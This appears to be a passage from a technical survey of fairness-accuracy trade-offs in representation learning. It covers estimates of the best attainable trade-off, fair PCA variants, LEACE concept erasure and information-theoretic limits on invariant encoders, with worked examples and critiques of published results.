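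Strict limits greatly reduced predictive performance. On Adult, with a limit of 3.5 points and δ = 0.01, FRG found no solution unless it aimed for a wider safety margin during training than the final test required. With a margin 1.75 to 2 times as wide, it returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs, but the AUC for income was only 0.59. With a margin 2.25 times as wide, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network came similarly close to parity on Adult with little loss of accuracy, but only for a single classifier, while FRG's limit is meant to hold for every classifier.

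## How far trained encoders lie from the best attainable trade-off

An encoder can lose accuracy because the data make the loss unavoidable or because its training method is poor. Telling these apart requires knowing the best trade-off that any encoder could reach. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, He and colleagues define such a limit for classifiers as the accuracy and fairness that no model can exceed for a given data distribution. A better method could recover any loss beyond what this limit makes unavoidable, but the limit has to be estimated.

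### A test for suboptimal encoders

Zhao and colleagues built a test from the two ends of the frontier. Randomizing between them reaches any point on the straight line that joins them, so an encoder on the wrong side of that line is suboptimal. In symbols, Z is suboptimal if

I(Z; A) / I(A; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (|p₀ − p₁| · H(A)) > 1

The denominators are the least leakage at full utility and the least uncertainty about Y at full invariance. In the lender's files, with equal groups, they are 0.030 and 0.2 bits. If an encoder leaks 0.02 bits about race and leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty about repayment, the sum is 0.02/0.030 + 0.1/0.2, or about 1.2. This is above 1, so a better encoder exists.

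An encoder can have a sum below 1 and still not be optimal. If the encoder leaked 0.012 bits, the sum would be 0.9. But the earlier three-code encoder, with code 2 reduced to 10% of each group, has the same utility and leaks only 0.0085 bits.

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to four encoders trained on Adult, with gender as A. The last column below follows from their estimates.

| Encoder | Information about income | Information about gender | Sum in the test |
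|---|---|---|---|
| Score from a logistic regression | 0.170 bits | 0.103 bits | 6.3 |
| Linear map | 0.171 bits | 0.109 bits | 6.5 |
| Neural network | 0.216 bits | 0.092 bits | 5.8 |
| Neural network with an adversary | 0.202 bits | 0.068 bits | 5.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that all four are suboptimal. But the test assumes that X determines both Y and A. On Adult, the second term alone exceeds 1 if more than 0.18 bits of uncertainty about income remain. To pass, an encoder would have to allow predictions equivalent to about 97% certainty about every person's income bracket. Census records probably don't contain enough information for that, in which case even the best possible encoder fails. The test therefore can't distinguish a poor method from noisy labels on Adult.

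Comparing the encoders with each other avoids this problem. The neural network's representation contains more information about income and less about gender than the logistic score, so the logistic score is suboptimal however noisy the labels are. Randomization gives a stricter comparison. If a lender used the adversarial encoder for a randomly chosen 84% of people and gave everyone else the same blank code, the result would be as informative about income as the logistic score but would leak only 0.057 bits about gender, little more than half as much as the logistic score does.

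The same comparison can show whether an adversary helped. On Adult it did, because using the unconstrained network for 94% of people would match the adversarial encoder's utility but leak 0.086 bits instead of 0.068. On Law School, a dataset of 1,823 law students with undergraduate grades as the target and gender again as A, the adversary apparently did not help. It lowered the explained variance from 0.022 to 0.018 for grades and from 0.012 to 0.010 for gender. Blanking out 18% of the unconstrained network's codes at random would have given the same values, to the precision reported.

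Zhao and colleagues describe all the Law School encoders as quite far from the theoretical frontier. Gender explains only about 3% of the variance in grades, so by their formula a fully invariant encoder could keep up to 97% of that variance. The unconstrained network kept only about half, so most of the distance from the frontier was present before any constraint was imposed.

### Limits set by the labels and by the data

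Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, deal with noisy labels by defining two limits. The data-space limit is the best trade-off for encoders that receive X. The label-space limit is the best trade-off for a hypothetical encoder that receives Y and A directly, so this limit depends only on how the labels are distributed. Trade-offs beyond the label-space limit are impossible. They call the region between the two limits "possible with extra data".

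The cost of invariance is the fall in the data-space limit as the constraint tightens, not the distance between the two limits. In the earlier example, the lender's files contain only a postal district. Half of all applicants live in the East, where 50% repay, and the rest live in the West, where 30% repay. The groups' base rates are 45% and 35%. An encoder that received Y and A would allow 100% accuracy without a constraint and 95% under parity. A classifier that sees only the district can do no better than predict that nobody repays, which is 60% accurate and satisfies parity. The limits are therefore 40 points apart without a constraint and 35 points apart under parity, but parity does not lower the accuracy attainable from the district.

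Each point on the data-space limit minimises

(1 − λ) · L_Y + λ · Dep(Z, A | Y)

where L_Y is the error in predicting Y, and Dep measures the dependence between Z and A among people with the same Y. This version is for equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires only equal true-positive rates, so its penalty covers only people with Y = 1. For demographic parity, the penalty covers everyone together.

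Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate the limits with a method called U-FaTE, which adds a trainable network to the kernel encoder of Sadeghi and colleagues. The network turns a photograph or a census record into features. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. With the network fixed, solve the kernel encoder's eigenvalue problem to get the best Z for the current features.
2. With the kernel encoder fixed, improve the network by gradient descent.

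A small classifier then learns to predict Y from Z. Its accuracy and the gap between groups give one point on the curve, and repeating this with other values of λ gives the rest. For the label-space limit, the network receives Y and A along with X.

### CelebA, Folktables and FairFace

Dehdashtian and colleagues began with two tasks from the earlier work on the kernel encoder, predicting high cheekbones on CelebA and employment in Washington State on Folktables. They kept the same sensitive attributes.

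Under equal opportunity and equalized odds, the two estimated limits were about 20 points of accuracy apart when the constraint was loose and about 40 points apart when it was strict. The label-space limit stayed close to 100%, because perfect predictions satisfy both criteria, so the estimated data-space limit fell from roughly 80% to roughly 60%. About half of the 40-point gap is therefore an estimate of the accuracy lost to the fairness constraint, and the other half was present without any constraint. Under demographic parity, the gap was at most about 20 points. A strict parity constraint lowers the label-space limit too, because base rates differ.

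The trained methods differed more in how much of the trade-off they covered than in their best accuracy. A network with an HSIC penalty, an adversarial method with a closed-form solver, and the kernel encoder were mostly close to the best accuracy, but none could reach the whole range of fairness levels. Ordinary adversarial training covered the whole range but was the least stable. The kernel encoder was the most stable, and under parity it came closest to the estimated data-space limit.

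The third dataset, FairFace, contains photographs of faces from seven racial groups. The task was to predict sex, with race as A. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by the gap between groups in percentage points.

| Encoder | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.4%, 1.3 | 91.6%, 3.0 | 92.5%, 6.1 |
| HSIC penalty | 91.0%, 1.3 | 93.4%, 2.1 | 91.4%, 5.9 |
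| Adversary with closed-form solver | 92.9%, 1.7 | 93.4%, 2.3 | 93.3%, 5.8 |
| Estimated data-space limit | 96.2%, 0.3 | 97.9%, 1.1 | 94.4%, 3.1 |
| Estimated label-space limit | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 3.1 |

Dehdashtian and colleagues report that a model can be made fair on FairFace without losing accuracy. For demographic parity this is only approximately true. The perfect classifier in the last row still has a gap of 3.1 points, because the proportion of each sex differs between the racial groups. Closing that gap completely would require the classifier to make some errors.

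By these estimates, all three trained methods were less accurate and less fair than they could have been, but the estimates are too imprecise to determine by how much. If fairness does not reduce attainable accuracy on this task, the best accuracy should be the same under all three criteria, yet the estimates for the data-space limit range from 94.4% to 97.9%. This 3.5-point spread is larger than the 1.9-point difference between adversarial training and the estimated limit under parity.

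### A thousand pretrained models

Dehdashtian and colleagues also compared more than 1,000 publicly available image models with the estimated limits. Over 100 were CLIP models, which can classify a photograph without further training by comparing its vector with the vectors of text descriptions. Over 900 were supervised models, and for each one the researchers trained a logistic regression to predict Y from the model's vectors.

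On CelebA, the CLIP models were inaccurate and far from the data-space limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues suspect this is because descriptions of cheekbones are rare in the models' training data. Some supervised models reached the limit, but only where the constraint was loose, with fairness gaps above 11 points under equal opportunity and equalized odds and above 20 points under parity.

On FairFace, the CLIP models predicted sex accurately, but the more accurate ones tended to be less fair. The more accurate supervised models tended to be fairer under equal opportunity and equalized odds. CLIP models trained on the CommonPool dataset tended to be fairer and less accurate than those trained on DataComp. None of these models was trained to be invariant to race or sex, so their distance from the limits is weak evidence of how well methods for enforcing invariance work.

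A few supervised models trained on large collections such as LAION and ImageNet-22K did better on FairFace than the estimated data-space limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that the extra training data took these models into the region "possible with extra data", but it is more likely that the estimate was too low. Extra training images can help a model find useful features in a photograph, but they can't add information to it. If the limit is a property of the data's distribution, as the paper says, no vector computed from the photograph can exceed it, whatever data the model was trained on.

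U-FaTE could easily produce such an error, since its training isn't guaranteed to find the best encoder. Dehdashtian and colleagues acknowledge that both estimated limits are likely to be suboptimal. The estimates could also err in the opposite direction. They were computed on all the available data, with no held-out set, to avoid a gap between training and test performance. But a network can fit peculiarities of its training data and then appear to reach a trade-off that no encoder could achieve on new people. A trained encoder may therefore be farther from the best attainable trade-off than estimated, or closer to it.

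### Estimates without training an encoder

More recent methods avoid training an encoder. Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, measure leakage by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, which is the largest parity gap of any classifier that uses Z. Their encoder may receive A, and both Y and A are binary. They prove two results that make the problem small:

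- Within a group, an encoder can treat people with the same probability of a positive label as identical, so it can ignore everything else in X.
- No code needs to combine more than one kind of person from each group. The three-code encoder for the lender's files has this form.

Their method, MIFPO, first trains an ordinary classifier for each group and calibrates its probabilities. It sorts people into bins by these probabilities, then works out how often people in each bin should receive each code. The constraints are linear and the objective is concave, so standard software can handle the problem, but the solution it finds may be only locally optimal.

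Kozdoba and colleagues compared MIFPO with five trained methods, including fair normalizing flows, FARE and the information-limiting method of Moyer and colleagues. On health records and two sets of census data, MIFPO's accuracy matched or exceeded theirs at almost every level of leakage. The exceptions must be estimation errors, because no encoder can exceed the true limit.

Kozdoba and colleagues also prove that, when utility is accuracy on Y, representations and single classifiers have the same frontier. A fair classifier's yes-or-no decision is a one-bit representation, and no classifier that receives only this bit can have a larger parity gap. Protecting against every later classifier therefore need not reduce accuracy on the original task, though a one-bit Z is of little use for other tasks.

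FRG, which tests its encoder on held-out people, has an AUC of 0.59 for predicting income on the Adult dataset. Releasing only the decisions of Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network, which came similarly close to parity, would give an AUC of at least about 0.66. Much of FRG's loss may therefore be avoidable, although the two figures are not fully comparable because those decisions might not pass FRG's test.

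Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, need even less information. For each person, their method uses only the group and a soft label, which is the probability that Y = 1. Under demographic parity, the best classifier that may use A applies a different threshold to this probability in each group:

½ + λ / (2w₁) for group 1, and ½ − λ / (2w₀) for group 0

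If the groups' shares w₀ and w₁ are equal and λ = 0.1, the thresholds are 60% and 40%. The soft labels also give the expected error of each decision, which is 0.3 for approving someone with a 70% chance of repaying. The method averages these errors, compares the groups' approval rates and searches for the λ that gives the desired parity gap. Sharma and colleagues prove that for any fixed λ the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows, if the soft labels are exact.

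They tested the method on synthetic data, on images with labels from many people, and on the Adult dataset. Its estimated error was lower than the error of three existing methods for fair classification, as a limit should be. MIFPO's estimate was lower still in almost all comparisons under demographic parity, although both methods used the same soft labels. In theory the two should agree, because the frontiers for representations and classifiers coincide. Sharma and colleagues argue that MIFPO solves a substitute problem with no guarantee of finding the true limit, so a method's distance from MIFPO's curve does not show its distance from the best trade-off. If they are right, comparisons with MIFPO make trained encoders look further from the best trade-off than they are.

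Their own estimate for Adult also has a weakness because its soft labels came from a logistic regression. If the regression gives someone a 95% chance of a high income when the true chance is 85%, the method counts an expected error of 5% instead of 15%, and the limit looks better than it is. With limited data, an estimated frontier can also be closer to the true one at some points than at others. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) derives bounds on this deviation for the whole frontier and shows that limited data affect the groups unequally.

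Like Dehdashtian and colleagues, the newer studies find that many trained methods fall short of the best trade-off. But they use different tasks and let the classifier or encoder receive A, so the earlier estimates of 20-to-40-point distances on CelebA and Folktables remain unconfirmed.

Improving one part of a method while keeping the rest gives more direct evidence of avoidable loss. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) modified an existing method that trains a classifier and then adjusts its threshold for each group. They kept the adjustment but trained the features to lie close to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. On real datasets, this consistently gave a better trade-off than the original method and matched or beat methods that need retraining for every level of fairness. With exact probabilities,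 adjusting the thresholds would already have been optimal, so the original method's extra loss came from what it had learned, not from the fairness constraint.

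## Reconstruction with linear encoders

When a representation has no fixed target Y, its utility is how accurately a decoder can reconstruct X from it. The simplest case is a linear encoder, whose outputs are weighted sums of the input features. The best linear encoder often has a closed-form solution, so unstable training does not add to the loss. But a linear encoder often has to discard harmless variation along with the sensitive attribute A, because it can only keep or drop whole directions in feature space.

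### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard linear encoder. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the previous ones. The representation Z consists of each applicant's coordinates along the first k directions, and the decoder rebuilds X from those coordinates. If Σ is the covariance matrix of X, the directions are the eigenvectors of Σ and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … .

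The squared reconstruction error is the total variance minus the variance along the k directions. PCA therefore minimises the error by maximising explained variance, the share of the total that Z captures. Suppose the lender's files contain two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1. With k = 1, PCA keeps the first feature, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and the error is 1.

### Removing the directions that reveal the group

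*Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Russell et al., 2023) starts from the requirement that no function of Z depends on A. A linear projection can't always meet this requirement. For example, if one group varies more than the other in every direction, their variances still differ after any projection (Lee, Cho et al., 2023, *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis*).

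Kleindessner and colleagues therefore require only that every linear function of Z is uncorrelated with A. For two groups, this means that the groups have the same average Z. Their method, fair PCA, has three steps:

1. Compute the difference between the groups' average feature vectors.
2. Remove that direction from the feature space.
3. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, equal averages imply full independence. Otherwise Z can still reveal A.

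Removing one direction lowers the variance that k components capture by at most v₁ − v_{k+1}. This is because the part of the span of the first k + 1 principal directions that is orthogonal to the removed direction has at least k dimensions, and any dimension lost from that span has a variance of at most v₁. The loss reaches this limit when the groups differ exactly along the first principal direction. In the two-feature example, fair PCA would then have to keep the second feature, and the error would rise from 1 to 4. By the same argument, removing m directions lowers the captured variance by at most the sum of the m largest eigenvalues minus the sum of v_{k+1} to v_{k+m}.

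Groups with equal means may still differ in their covariances, for example if incomes are more spread out in one group. An earlier method by Olfat and Aswani (2019) limits differences in both means and covariances. As Kleindessner and colleagues explain, it approximates the two groups by Gaussians and derives an upper limit on how well a linear classifier can tell them apart. This limit is lowest when the means and covariances match. The method then minimises reconstruction error with a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation that becomes slow with many features. In a test with 100 features, it took more than 2,000 seconds, while the methods by Kleindessner and colleagues each took at most half a second with 800 features.

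Matching the groups' covariances exactly can be impossible, so later methods instead remove the directions in which the groups differ most. Lee, Cho and colleagues remove the top m eigenvectors of the difference between the groups' second-moment matrices (the averages of xxᵀ), along with the difference in means. The user chooses m, and a larger m matches the groups more closely but reduces the explained variance. Kleindessner and colleagues have a similar variant that keeps only the directions in which the groups' covariances differ least.

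Even matching the groups' means and covariances may not be enough to make them indistinguishable. In *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) constructed two groups in three dimensions with almost the same means and covariances but different shapes. The groups still looked different after Olfat and Aswani's method reduced the data to two dimensions. Lee, Kim and colleagues instead maximise explained variance subject to a limit on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups' projections. They turn the limit into a penalty and raise its weight while the MMD is too high. The problem is not convex, so their guarantee covers only local optima.

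### What each direction costs

Kleindessner and colleagues compared these methods on the Adult census data, which had 97 features after preprocessing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The results below are for ten components. The number of removed directions follows from the settings they report.

| Method | Directions removed | Variance explained | MMD² | Linear classifier: accuracy, parity gap | Neural network: accuracy, parity gap |
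|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0 | 21.8% | 0.195 | 82.7%, 18 points | 89.1%, 20 points |
| Fair PCA (means) | 1 | 19.6% | 0.014 | 81.3%, 4 points | 88.2%, 16 points |
| Fair PCA (means and covariances) | 15 | 15.8% | 0.005 | 75.1%, 0 points | 87.1%, 15 points |
| Fair PCA (means and covariances) | 49 | 12.8% | 0.004 | 75.1%, 0 points | 82.9%, 7 points |
| MMD limit, loose | – | 18.9% | 0.005 | 80.5%, 3 points | 86.8%, 8 points |
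| MMD limit, strict | – | 12.4% | 0.002 | 75.1%, 0 points | 80.3%, 4 points |

Removing the first direction lowered explained variance by 2.2 points and eliminated 93% of MMD². Removing the next 14 lowered explained variance by another 3.8 points but reduced MMD² by only 0.009. Per point of explained variance lost, removing the first direction reduced leakage about 36 times as much as removing the next 14. The explained variance lost for each further reduction in leakage rises steeply, as on the frontier for numerical targets.

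At the loose setting, the MMD limit reached the same MMD² as removing 15 directions but kept three more points of explained variance, and the neural network's parity gap was about half as large. Differences in covariance only roughly indicate which directions reveal the group.

The linear classifier, at 75.1% accuracy, no longer used the representation and predicted a low income for everyone. The neural network still predicted well, and its predictions differed between the groups almost as much as before, so most of the usable leakage was non-linear. Its accuracy of up to 89% is higher than the roughly 85% that other studies report on Adult, so these figures are comparable only with each other.

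In a test on synthetic Gaussian data, ordinary PCA explained about 50% of the variance with an MMD² above 0.5. Fair PCA explained over 30% with an MMD² below 0.07. The competing methods reached an even lower MMD² but approximated the data less well.

For users who want less strict removal, Kleindessner and colleagues propose supplementing the fair coordinates with the ordinary PCA coordinates, scaled by a factor λ from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that for any λ above 0 the result contains everything that ordinary PCA would reveal. The scaling makes the added coordinates hard to use in models trained with a penalty on large weights, but it doesn't prevent leakage, because an insurer who wants to know applicants' race can multiply them by 1/λ.

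### LEACE: the smallest change that defeats linear probes

PCA reduces the number of dimensions, but many users want to remove A and leave the data otherwise intact. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found the smallest edit that does this for linear probes. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear probe predicts A better than a constant guess, under any convex loss.
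- Every group has the same average vector.
- Every feature has zero covariance with A.

If all groups have the same average vector, no linear probe can predict a person's group better than a constant prediction does under a convex loss. Replacing each person's vector with their group's average cannot raise the probe's average loss, and when these averages are equal, the replacement gives the probe the same input for everyone.

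Many edits satisfy these conditions. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine map that satisfies them with the smallest average squared change to the data. It rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance and the features are uncorrelated, removes the direction that covaries with A, and reverses the rescaling. For a single attribute, with c as the vector of covariances between the features and A, the formula simplifies to

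Z = X − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(X − E[X]) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

and the average squared change is ‖c‖² / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

Suppose the two uncorrelated features, with variances 4 and 1, have the same covariance t with A. Their vector of covariances with A, (t, t), lies along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Projecting orthogonally to this direction removes the component (X₁ + X₂)/√2, whose variance is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, half of the total variance of 5.

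With mean-zero features, the orthogonal cut subtracts the plain average ½X₁ + ½X₂ from both features. Other weighted averages aX₁ + bX₂ also work. After the subtraction, each feature's covariance with A is t − (a + b)t, which is zero whenever a + b = 1. The average has variance 4a² + b², and subtracting it from two features changes the data by twice that. The minimum is at a = 0.2 and b = 0.8:

2 · (4 · 0.2² + 0.8²) = 2 · 0.8 = 1.6

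The general formula gives the same number, 2t² / (t²/4 + t²) = 1.6. LEACE changes the data less because it relies mostly on the feature with the smaller variance.

The two outputs nevertheless contain the same information, the difference X₁ − X₂. The orthogonal cut turns the features into ½(X₁ − X₂) and −½(X₁ − X₂), and LEACE turns them into 0.8(X₁ − X₂) and −0.2(X₁ − X₂). A linear decoder trained after the orthogonal cut would rescale each feature and also reach an error of 1.6. The advantage of LEACE therefore matters most when an existing model has to use the edited vectors without retraining. Similarly, the explained variance in the fair PCA experiments assumes a decoder that puts each coordinate back along its own direction. This decoder is optimal for ordinary PCA but usually not for fair PCA, so a retrained linear decoder could reconstruct the data more accurately.

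The covariance t cancels out of the calculation, so removing a weak dependence on A increases reconstruction error as much as removing a strong one. This happens because the encoder is linear and doesn't receive A. Suppose the two groups are equally large and their averages differ by 1 in each feature. An encoder that receives A can equalise the averages by shifting everyone half a unit per feature towards the overall average, which changes the data by 2 · 0.5² = 0.5. If the averages differed by 0.1, the change would be 0.005. LEACE would change the data by 1.6 in both cases, because it also removes the variation within each group along the affected direction.

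A single direction is usually a small part of high-dimensional data. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a binary A, LEACE removes at most one direction of the rescaled data. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the vectors that BERT, a language model, produced for short biographies. Accuracy in predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they retrained the classifier on the edited vectors.

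Belrose and colleagues also compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection. They removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun, from every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. They conclude that SAL damages useful features that LEACE leaves intact. Part of the difference may have another cause, since SAL also lacks the constant term that keeps the average vector unchanged.

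SPLICE, which also preserves the covariance between X and Y, must change the data at least as much as LEACE, since LEACE's change is the minimum.

The guarantee covers only average losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank the groups differently when their averages are equal. In the earlier credit-score example, both groups average 0, yet 60% of the time a random member of group 1 outscores a random member of group 0. Non-linear probes can also recover more about the sensitive attribute, as the neural network did on Adult.

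### Keeping directions that predict the target

PCA chooses directions by their variance in X, so it can discard a low-variance direction that predicts Y well. Partial least squares (PLS) instead chooses directions whose covariance with Y is largest. De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues (2025), in *PLS-Based Approach for Fair Representation Learning*, added a penalty for covariance with A. Each direction w, a vector of length 1, maximises

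Cov(wᵀX, Y)² − η · Cov(wᵀX, A)²

and each component must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The weight η plays the role of λ.

Let θ be the angle between the vector of the features' covariances with Y and the corresponding vector for A. For the first component, w points along the vector for Y when there is no penalty. With a very large η, w must be perpendicular to the vector for A, and the component's squared covariance with Y is multiplied by 1 − cos² θ. The more closely the features that covary with Y match those that covary with A, the more of this covariance the penalty removes.

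De-Diego and colleagues measured covariance with Y, covariance with A and reconstruction error on six datasets. Each cell below gives the values at η = 0, 1 and 10.

| Dataset | Squared covariance with Y | Squared covariance with A | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (A is gender) | 0.323, 0.290, 0.203 | 0.135, 0.047, 0.002 | 0.789, 0.794, 0.803 |
| Diabetes (race) | 0.034, 0.033, 0.029 | 0.007, 0.001, 0.000 | 0.744, 0.740, 0.744 |
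| COMPAS (race) | 0.472, 0.452, 0.308 | 0.065, 0.042, 0.006 | 0.095, 0.152, 0.242 |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 0.556, 0.495, 0.136 | 0.597, 0.310, 0.010 | 0.195, 0.209, 0.258 |
| Law School (race) | 0.039, 0.013, 0.002 | 0.032, 0.005, 0.000 | 0.240, 0.392, 0.474 |

The sixth dataset, German Credit, showed no steady trend beyond η = 1.

At η = 10, the representation kept 86% of the squared covariance with Y on Diabetes, 63% on Adult, 24% on Communities and Crime and 5% on Law School. Reconstruction error hardly changed on Adult and Diabetes, where the components reconstructed little of X even without a penalty. It nearly doubled on Law School, which has only three features, so losing one direction removes a large part of the data.

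These changes are due partly to the penalty and partly to the number of components, which De-Diego and colleagues chose separately for each η. On COMPAS, the number fell from six to five at η = 1 and to two at η = 2, which would by itself raise the reconstruction error. The comparison is cleaner on Adult, where the number was five at both η = 0 and η = 1. Between these two settings, leakage fell by 65%, squared covariance with Y fell by 10%, and the reconstruction error rose by less than 1%. The covariances are imprecise, since they are averages over three random splits with standard deviations of about half the average.

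Reconstruction error did not reliably indicate predictive performance. On COMPAS, it rose from 0.095 to 0.168 between η = 0 and η = 2, while the accuracy of a logistic regression stayed at 89%. The rate of positive predictions in one group also stayed at about 80% of the rate in the other, so the penalty did not improve parity. On Communities and Crime, where Y is a rate of violent crime, the squared error of a linear regression fell from 0.034 to 0.028 at η = 1, but that of a boosted-tree model rose from 0.025 to 0.032.

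On Adult, logistic regression was 84.0% accurate at η = 0, 83.3% at η = 1 and 76.1% at η = 2. The ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions at these settings was 0.24, 0.23 and 1, so the groups reached parity only when the classifier gave everyone the same prediction. De-Diego and colleagues also report that, with two components on Adult, both their method and fair PCA achieve full parity, with accuracy above 83% for their method and 76.5% for fair PCA. The result for their method is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which logistic regression with 83.3% accuracy was far from parity.

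### Equal reconstruction quality is a different aim

Some methods called fair PCA are designed to reconstruct every group's data about equally well, not to hide A. Ordinary PCA minimises the average reconstruction error, so it can represent a group poorly if that group is small or varies in unusual directions.

Xu, Yang and Wood (2026), in *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, use a criterion they credit to Samadi and colleagues (2018). A group's regret is its reconstruction error minus the error it would have if PCA with the same number of components were fitted to that group alone. Subtracting that error accounts for some groups' data being harder to compress. The method minimises the overall error plus λ times the largest regret.

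They prove that a small λ usually lowers the largest regret by about 2ζλ and raises the overall error by about ζλ², where ζ depends on the groups' covariances. Dividing λ by ten therefore divides the reduction in largest regret by about ten and the increase in overall error by about a hundred.

The one-component case shows why. Rotating the kept direction by a small angle φ from the first principal direction towards the second raises the overall error by about (v₁ − v₂)φ². This increase has no linear term because PCA minimizes the overall error. The worst-off group's error is generally not at its own minimum, so it falls by about 2sφ, where s is that group's covariance between the two directions. The best angle is λs/(v₁ − v₂), which gives ζ = s²/(v₁ − v₂). With v₁ − v₂ = 3, s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the regret falls by about 0.067 and the overall error rises by about 0.003.

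If s is zero, a small rotation doesn't help the worst-off group, and ordinary PCA remains optimal until λ passes some threshold. The same happens if several groups tie for the largest regret and need rotations that cancel out.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on wrist accelerometer data from 6,055 participants in a US health survey. Each person's record was an average day of activity in 288 five-minute intervals. They formed four age groups, gave them equal weight and kept two components, which explained about 45% of the variance. They fitted the method on 80% of participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 30 random splits.

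| λ | Median fall in largest regret | Median rise in overall error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.053% |
| 0.2 | 24.8% | 0.153% |
| 0.4 | 24.9% | 0.180% |

At λ = 0.1, the largest regret fell in 29 of the 30 splits. Only participants aged 6 to 17 benefited, with their median regret dropping from 291 to 237. Regret rose in the three older groups, for example from 151 to 179 among those aged 18 to 39. Doubling λ nearly tripled the loss in reconstruction quality, while the further reduction in the largest regret was much smaller.

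These figures do not show that age could be hidden with an equally small loss of reconstruction quality. Passing X on unchanged gives every group zero regret but reveals everything X contains about A. Xu and colleagues also subtracted each age group's average profile before fitting, so their criterion ignores the differences in averages that fair PCA removes first. Reconstructing children's activity more accurately could even make it easier to tell from Z that someone is a child.

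A small penalty on leakage can have the same favourable start, since the overall error is just as flat around ordinary PCA. But this requires that a small rotation reduces leakage to first order, and it says nothing about the cost of removing the rest. In the two-feature example, suppose that the groups' averages differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. With one component, measure leakage by the squared difference between the groups' average Z. If the kept direction rotates by φ, the penalised error is

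1 + 3 sin² φ + λ cos² φ

For any λ below 3, the minimum is at φ = 0°, so the penalty does not change the encoder. Above 3, the minimum is at φ = 90°, where the encoder drops the first feature. As λ crosses 3, leakage jumps from 1 to 0 and the reconstruction error jumps from 1 to 4.

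## Reconstruction with neural autoencoders

A linear encoder has to keep or drop whole directions, but a neural autoencoder does not. It can give an input from one group the same code as an input from the other group and preserve every other difference, so in principle it can hide A and lose much less of X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what a fully invariant Z can retain:

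I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once the group is known. The limit follows from the earlier split of the information in Z into leakage and what goes beyond A. If the encoder receives only X, then

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

Full invariance makes the leakage zero, and the second part cannot exceed H(X | A).

Suppose X is one of the numbers 1 to 8, all equally likely, with 1 to 4 in group 0 and 5 to 8 in group 1. Specifying the number takes 3 bits. One of those bits specifies the group A, so a fully invariant Z can keep at most 2. An encoder reaches this limit by outputting each number's rank within its group, so that 2 and 6 share a code. A decoder that also receives A can rebuild X exactly from the rank. A decoder without A cannot distinguish 2 from 6, so if it picks one, it is correct half the time. To minimise the expected squared error,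 it would instead output the midpoint, 4, which gives a squared error of 4 in either case.

With any invariant encoder, a decoder without A has an error of at least 4, because the earlier regression formula w₀ · w₁ · W₂² also applies when the target is X itself, and here it gives 0.25 · 4² = 4. Always outputting the overall average, 4.5, gives an error of 5.25, so this decoder gains little from Z even though Z holds two of the three bits.

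The number of bits also doesn't show which inputs share a code. If the encoder pairs 1 with 8, 2 with 7, 3 with 6 and 4 with 5, Z still keeps 2 bits and a decoder with A still makes no errors. But every pair now has the midpoint 4.5, so a decoder without A learns nothing useful. Bits about X also may not help predict Y. In the earlier coin example, the one bit that an invariant Z can keep reaches the limit and lets a decoder with A rebuild X, but is useless on its own for predicting Y.

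### Between full and no erasure

Now suppose Z must hold at least u bits about X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* takes bounds on the least possible leakage, ε(u), from earlier work by Calmon and colleagues:

max(0, u − H(X | A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

The lower bound follows from the same split. Apart from information about the group A, Z can hold at most H(X | A) bits about X, so anything more must be information about A. The upper bound comes from a randomized encoder that sends X unchanged with some probability and a blank code otherwise.

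For the eight numbers, the minimum leakage for an encoder that keeps 2.5 bits is between 0.5 and 0.83 bits. An encoder can reach 0.5 bits by sending the rank half the time and the number itself the other half. The paper mistakenly describes the upper bound as the minimum leakage once erasure is incomplete, when it only guarantees that some encoder leaks no more than this. In this example, each extra bit about X beyond the second adds one bit of leakage, so the frontier has no steep final stretch like the one for numerical targets.

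### Perfect erasure functions

The paper also constructs encoders that remove A completely, which it calls perfect erasure functions. It assumes that there are finitely many inputs, that there are more inputs than values of A, and that no input occurs in more than one group. If the groups have the same list of probabilities up to reordering, the encoder matches each group's inputs one to one with a shared set of codes, as the rank encoder does.

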